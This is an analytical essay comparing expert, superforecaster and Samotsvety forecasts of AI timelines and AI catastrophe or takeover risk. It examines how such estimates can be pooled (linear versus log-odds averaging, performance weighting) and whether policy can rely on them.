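In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium such as agriculture, and level 10 is the rise of humans. The table covers only people who answered both times, so changes in the panel don't affect the comparison.

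| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, closing about half of the gap. They ended slightly above where the experts had started. If the superforecasters had been right in 2025, we would expect the experts to have lowered their forecasts toward the superforecasters' instead of raising them.

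These are averages, and most individuals hardly changed their forecasts. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. So the overall shift comes from slightly more people raising their forecasts than lowering them.

On some questions about timing, superforecasters now expect AI milestones sooner than experts do. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that where the two groups disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast.

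Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and finds that they underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did so by less, and Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Experts were cautious in LEAP as well. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI had solved one by September 2026.

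The superforecasters' move toward the experts may not be independent support for the experts' view. Superforecasters read what AI experts write, and some may have moved simply by giving expert opinion more weight, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. The LEAP experts' estimates of catastrophe are also much nearer to the XPT superforecasters' than to Samotsvety's, so convergence between LEAP's two groups provides little evidence for or against Samotsvety's high estimate of 25%.

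### Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project

Samotsvety doesn't seem to have published a new takeover estimate since 2022. In October 2024, it did publish its members' probabilities for various catastrophes, each defined as causing more than a million direct deaths in at least one of the next ten years. The six members who answered for AI gave estimates from 1% to 40%. The geometric mean of odds gives 10%, while a simple average gives 17%. The estimates for war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%) were higher than for AI. One member wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%."

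A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, and the AI category overlaps with war. One member gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and put the chance of a million AI-caused deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a million AI-caused deaths is then also 40%, but that includes deaths from wars fought with AI as well as from misuse and takeover.

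The group's 10% is roughly what we would expect from its 2022 numbers. If takeover risk builds up in step with Samotsvety's AGI forecasts, about 11 of its 25 percentage points fall within 20 years of 2022, and perhaps half of those, or 5 to 6 points, by 2034. Wars and misuse could easily make up the rest of the 10%. There is no sign of a large revision in either direction, though six people are too few to rule one out.

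Eli Lifland, who helped found Samotsvety, has revised his views on timing more publicly through the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was their single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Ten months on, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They have since raised that estimate to about 75%.

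Since then, the project's forecasts have moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

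A bigger jump came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 at less than 4%.

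All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The same forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP's superforecasters expect a broadly similar, probably easier milestone in 2047. Their timelines now match Samotsvety's from 2022, but are still longer than those of Samotsvety's co-founder.

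The project's forecasts have been too fast and then too slow, roughly as a calibrated forecaster's might be. But swings can also come from overreaction, which makes revisions predictable in a different way, because forecasters who overreact tend to move back. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are overreacting now. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at almost everything. This objection is sound, and it applies even more to forecasts of risk, which depends on what happens after that step.

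Other people's forecasts have also moved. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Many others are skeptical.

LEAP's AGI survey closed in May, before METR's report and the Millennium Prize result. An outsider who is confident that LEAP's superforecasters will give an earlier date next time should already plan around the date she expects them to give, rather than 2047.

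### Whether risk estimates rose too

A forecaster can expect advanced AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, about 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

LEAP asked about catastrophe directly in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' median estimates under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The institute has also published the same experts' median estimates that assume no scenario. Both surveys in the table use a 10% threshold for a catastrophe.

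| Deadline | LEAP experts if progress is slow | LEAP experts if progress is rapid | LEAP experts overall | XPT AI experts, 2022 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |

The overall figure should be an average of the scenarios:

Overall risk = P(slow) × risk if slow + P(moderate) × risk if moderate + P(rapid) × risk if rapid

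In LEAP's 2025 results, the average expert gave 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If we assume a moderate-case risk of 4.5%, the geometric mean of the 2% risk under slow progress and the 10% risk under rapid progress, the overall risk for 2100 is 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.5% + 0.23 × 10%, or about 5.1%. The experts' direct answer was 5%, so their forecasts are consistent with each other.

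However, the weights are not quite probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The institute has since corrected the wording. The critique also argues that even the slow scenario is close to AGI. If so, the three scenarios leave out worlds in which AI stalls, and the weighted figure is a little too high.

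Faster timelines don't change the overall risk much. It rises from 5% to 7% with a 50% chance of rapid progress, 40% of moderate and 10% of slow.

Even if progress is rapid, LEAP's experts give 10% by 2100, less than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without any such condition. The difference in who answered could explain the whole drop, because the XPT figure comes from 30 AI specialists, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers. The table therefore doesn't establish that experts became less worried while AI was advancing faster than they expected.

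It would be more useful to know whether the superforecasters' estimate has risen from 2.13%, but the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question. We can at least work out what the superforecasters' extinction forecast should be if only their timelines had changed. After the XPT, they put extinction by 2100 at 1% given AGI by 2070 and at 0.225% overall. With a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, the AGI case contributes 0.13 percentage points of the 0.225% and the case without it contributes the other 0.095, which implies a risk of about 0.11% without AGI by 2070. Raising the chance of AGI to 60% gives 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 0.64%, nearly three times the old total.

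The same multiplier would raise their 2.13% forecast for mass death to about 6%. If their actual median in 2026 is well below that, they may have come to think AGI is less dangerous, or LEAP's easier definition may account for much of the change in their timelines. A median well above 6% would suggest they had become more worried about AGI itself.

Both 6% and the experts' 10% for rapid progress are still far below Samotsvety's 25%, although a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill a tenth of humanity. A superforecaster could fully accept Samotsvety's 2022 timelines and still give a much lower estimate of the risk.

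LEAP's superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, slightly more than the experts' 62%. They also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In their written reasons, some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Lifland and the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed most about whether people could contain the damage in this way, and that question remains unsettled after four years of revised timelines.

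## Combining the forecasts, or declining to use them

An outsider who can't decide which group to trust can average the two estimates, use neither, or look for decisions that would be the same under both. There are several ways to average, and they give very different answers when the estimates are this far apart.

### Two averages of the same two estimates

For illustration, treat 0.38% and 25% as estimates of one event, although they aren't. The simplest method is a linear average, where w is the weight on the high estimate:

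Linear average = w × 25% + (1 − w) × 0.38%

With equal weights, this gives 12.7%.

Samotsvety's method, the geometric mean of odds, averages log odds instead:

Log odds of the average = w × log odds of 25% + (1 − w) × log odds of 0.38%

In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 0.38% is about 1 to 262. With equal weights, the method multiplies 3 by 262 and takes the square root. That gives odds of about 1 to 28, or 3.4%.

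| Weight on the low estimate | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 15.6% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| 62% | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| 97.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Suppose she starts with an equally weighted linear average, which gives 12.7%. Raising the superforecasters' weight to 80% cuts this to 5.3%. If she instead keeps equal weights but switches to the geometric mean of odds, the result is 3.4%. The choice of rule can therefore matter as much as which group she favors.

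Even a small weight on the high estimate keeps a linear average from being very low. A weight of just over 2.5% keeps the average above 1%, so someone who is 97% sure that the superforecasters are right should still plan for a risk above 1%. With the geometric mean of odds, it takes a weight of about 22% on the high estimate to keep the result above 1%.

The geometric mean is much more sensitive to tiny probabilities than the linear average is. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration moved from 0.000001% to 0.0001%. If we weight this skeptic and Samotsvety equally, the linear average is 12.5% both before and after the change. The geometric mean rises tenfold, from 0.006% to 0.06%, because of a number the skeptic had little confidence in.

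Each group's headline figure also depends on how its members' answers are combined. The superforecasters' 0.38% is a median. If one of the 88 had switched from 0.38% to 25%, the median would hardly have moved, but a linear average would have risen by 0.28 percentage points.

### When to use which average

Linear averaging is correct if one group has the right probability and you don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for it for this reason. If there is a 50% chance that the right number is 0.38% and a 50% chance that it is 25%, the overall probability is 12.7%.

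The essay also shows that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging their log odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

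A reader objected with a lottery example. Nine people put a ticket's chance of winning at one in 100 million, and the tenth person puts it at one in ten. The linear average is about 1%, which would make the ticket a great buy. Another reader replied with a case where the outlier is right. Nine people guess whether they will catch a virus with a certain gene sequence, while the tenth has looked up the sequence and found that it belongs to the Covid virus. The numbers are the same in both cases, so any averaging rule would give the same result for both.

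The argument for averaging log odds is that a piece of evidence changes someone's log odds by an amount that measures its strength, so averaging log odds averages the strength of everyone's evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis partly about combining forecasts, uses the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert checks under the first bed, another checks under the second, and neither sees a monster. Each gives the bed she checked a 0.04% chance and splits the rest equally between the other two. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed only about 50%, but averaging in log odds gives it about 95%, which is much more sensible.

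Averaging log odds, rather than adding up the evidence, is a compromise for judges whose evidence partly overlaps. It gives too little weight to evidence that is entirely separate. The thesis illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 3/4, because there is twice as much evidence.

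Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, make similar distinctions. They recommend geometric averaging when people share the same information but interpret it differently, and multiplying probabilities when their information is private. They think linear averaging is justified as a fair procedure, for example when a committee needs a compromise, but not as a way to reflect the evidence.

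Adding the evidence isn't practical for AI risk, because it requires knowing what probability the forecasters started from, and nobody does. Suppose both groups began at 1%. The superforecasters must then have seen mild evidence against a catastrophe and Samotsvety strong evidence for one, and adding the two gives about 11%. If both began at 10%, the combined answer falls to about 1%, because the same final estimates now imply strong evidence against a catastrophe and mild evidence for one.

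Dietrich and List also defend geometric averaging with a principle called external Bayesianity, which requires the same result whether people update on news before their forecasts are averaged or the average is updated afterwards. Suppose some news is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The geometric mean rises from 3.4% to 6.7% in either order. Linear averaging gives 20.4% if each group updates first and 22.5% if the averaging comes first.

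The outsider can avoid this seemingly serious flaw in linear averaging by also updating how much she trusts each group. The news was more probable on Samotsvety's view, so her weight on Samotsvety should rise from 50% to about 55%. Averaging the updated forecasts with the new weights gives 22.5%, the same result as averaging first and then updating.

Pettigrew and Weisberg find in *Geometric Pooling* that linear and geometric averaging can agree. Suppose you see 70 heads in 100 flips of a coin and a colleague sees 30 heads in a different 100. Taking the geometric average of the probabilities you each assign to every possible bias of the coin gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 flips. That has the right proportion of heads but understates the evidence, since there were 200 flips. For a wide range of starting beliefs, the pooled chance of heads on the next flip is then exactly the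 linear average of your prediction and your colleague's.

On ordinary questions, averaging log odds tends to be slightly more accurate than averaging probabilities. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for averaging probabilities. Without the extra weight, the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weights mattered more than the averaging rule. The rule may matter more than the weights for AI risk, where the estimates are much further apart.

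The outsider's main problem is that she doesn't know whose judgment to trust. Samotsvety and a separate group of superforecasters had both studied Carlsmith's report, so they had similar evidence. The linear average is therefore the better choice for her, even though averaging log odds does slightly better on everyday questions. Using it this way makes the simplifying assumption that one of the groups is right, though both could be wrong.

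### Weighting by past accuracy

Equal weights are a natural default, but engineers and scientists often weight experts by their scores. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by Roger Cooke, which works in four steps:

1. Experts answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst has the answers or soon will. One study asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)
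2. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the answers will fall below her range, 5% above it, and 45% on each side of her median within it.
3. The analyst tests how well the actual pattern fits those percentages, and multiplies the resulting p-value by a score for how narrow the ranges are. Experts whose p-value is below a cutoff get no weight.
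4. The analyst takes a linear average of the experts' distributions for the real question, using these weights.

Performance weighting has a good record. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analyzed 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They also shuffled the answers at random among the experts in each panel, and found that the real experts differed in performance far more than luck would explain.

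These results still come from calibration questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* notes that true out-of-sample validation is rarely possible, and an AI catastrophe is an extreme case. The method also needs calibration questions that resemble the real one and that both groups have answered. Hardly any exist for AI takeover.

AI benchmarks could serve as calibration questions, but their results tend to move together. If the answers share a common cause, one surprise can push all of them outside an expert's ranges, so she looks badly calibrated after a single mistake. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found that in simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. It also found that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried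 about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Adding more questions doesn't solve this. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they count as at most about 15 independent questions, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 7.

Neither general track records nor scores on AI questions could justify an outsider giving either side a weight much above 62%. With weights between 38% and 62%, the linear average runs from 9.7% to 15.6%, and the geometric mean of odds from 2.0% to 5.7%. The ranges don't overlap, so for anyone this unsure about the groups, the choice of averaging rule matters more than the exact weights.

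Shared information also makes it risky to add more groups. If the outsider added four more groups that had mostly copied the superforecasters, her equally weighted linear average would fall from 12.7% to 4.5% without any new evidence. Adding groups that had copied Samotsvety would similarly inflate her estimate.

### The case for refusing to use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic.

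Insurers estimate a driver's risk of a car accident from the past accidents of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate AI risk in the same way, using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids so large that no one has seen one hit, because they know how often smaller ones hit and can work out how much energy would cause a global disaster. There is no comparable theoretical model of the technology and politics that AI risk depends on.

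A forecaster who relies on judgment, without past cases or theory, can only ask people to trust her record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record could show skill at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. The other is clearly better, but it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident that their logarithmic scores would show the difference, and about a trillion with Brier scores.

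They also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, and because some scoring rules penalize a forecaster much more for missing a rare event than for overestimating its chance. More fundamentally, they argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify as such a reason. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using forecasts, so an individual could accept their argument and still use a forecast to make plans.

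The point about rare events is correct, but it applies better to a dispute between 1% and one in a million than to this one. If a forecaster regularly gave 25% to events with a true chance of 0.38%, the error would soon be obvious, because 16 independent events that each had a 25% chance would all fail to happen only 1% of the time. Neither group has a record of such mistakes, so if one of them is badly wrong, the error is probably specific to AI. The lack of comparable cases is therefore the stronger part of the argument.

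Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasters are too worried applies better to Samotsvety than to the XPT superforecasters, few of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup. They mention that estimates could also be too low, but set this aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the low estimate more accurate.

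Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident about restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because a government that refuses to use a probability still has to accept or reject each policy, and each choice makes sense only if the risk is above or below some level.

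Another reader pointed out that a forecast usually includes people's efforts to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the chance of extinction might be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Some XPT teams gave low estimates partly because they expected regulation to reduce the risk. If a government decided not to regulate because the forecast was only 0.38%, that decision could make the forecast wrong.

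### Decisions that don't depend on the choice

Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect what to do. Before and after the tournament, XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on those risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear weapons than to AI.

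The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they still put AI first for extra money, possibly because they thought it had received too little so far. A foundation with a fixed budget for existential risks could therefore favor AI without choosing between the groups. But the question was about money already meant for such risks, so the answers don't help anyone decide how large the budget should be.

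For that, it helps to work out how high the risk must be before an action is worth its cost:

Threshold probability = cost ÷ (loss from a catastrophe × share of the risk that the action removes)

To use invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing $1,000 trillion, and an action would cut the risk by a tenth. The action's expected benefit is $380 billion if the risk is 0.38%, and $25 trillion if it is 25%.

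| Cost of the action | Threshold | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 5% | No | Yes |
| $30 trillion | 30% | No | No |

The outsider needs to choose between the groups only for actions with thresholds between 0.38% and 25%. The $5 trillion action is one of these, and whether it is worth the cost also depends on how she averages the forecasts. With equal weights, it is worth the cost on the linear average of 12.7% but not on the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.4%. If she thinks each group has a 50% chance of being right, she should average the two expected benefits, which gives $12.7 trillion, the same as using the linear average.

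An action that looks worthwhile on both risk estimates may not be if the groups also disagree about how well it would work. Many people with low estimates expect companies and governments to deal with dangerous AI anyway, so they may think an extra safety program would add little. If, on their view, the program removed only a hundredth of the risk, its expected benefit would be $38 billion, and spending $100 billion on it would no longer be worthwhile.

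Some policies could also make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this of restrictions on AI development, and if they are right, a higher risk estimate weakens the case for restrictions. An outsider can't find out whether they are right by choosing between 0.38% and 25%, because neither number is an estimate of how much a policy would change the risk.
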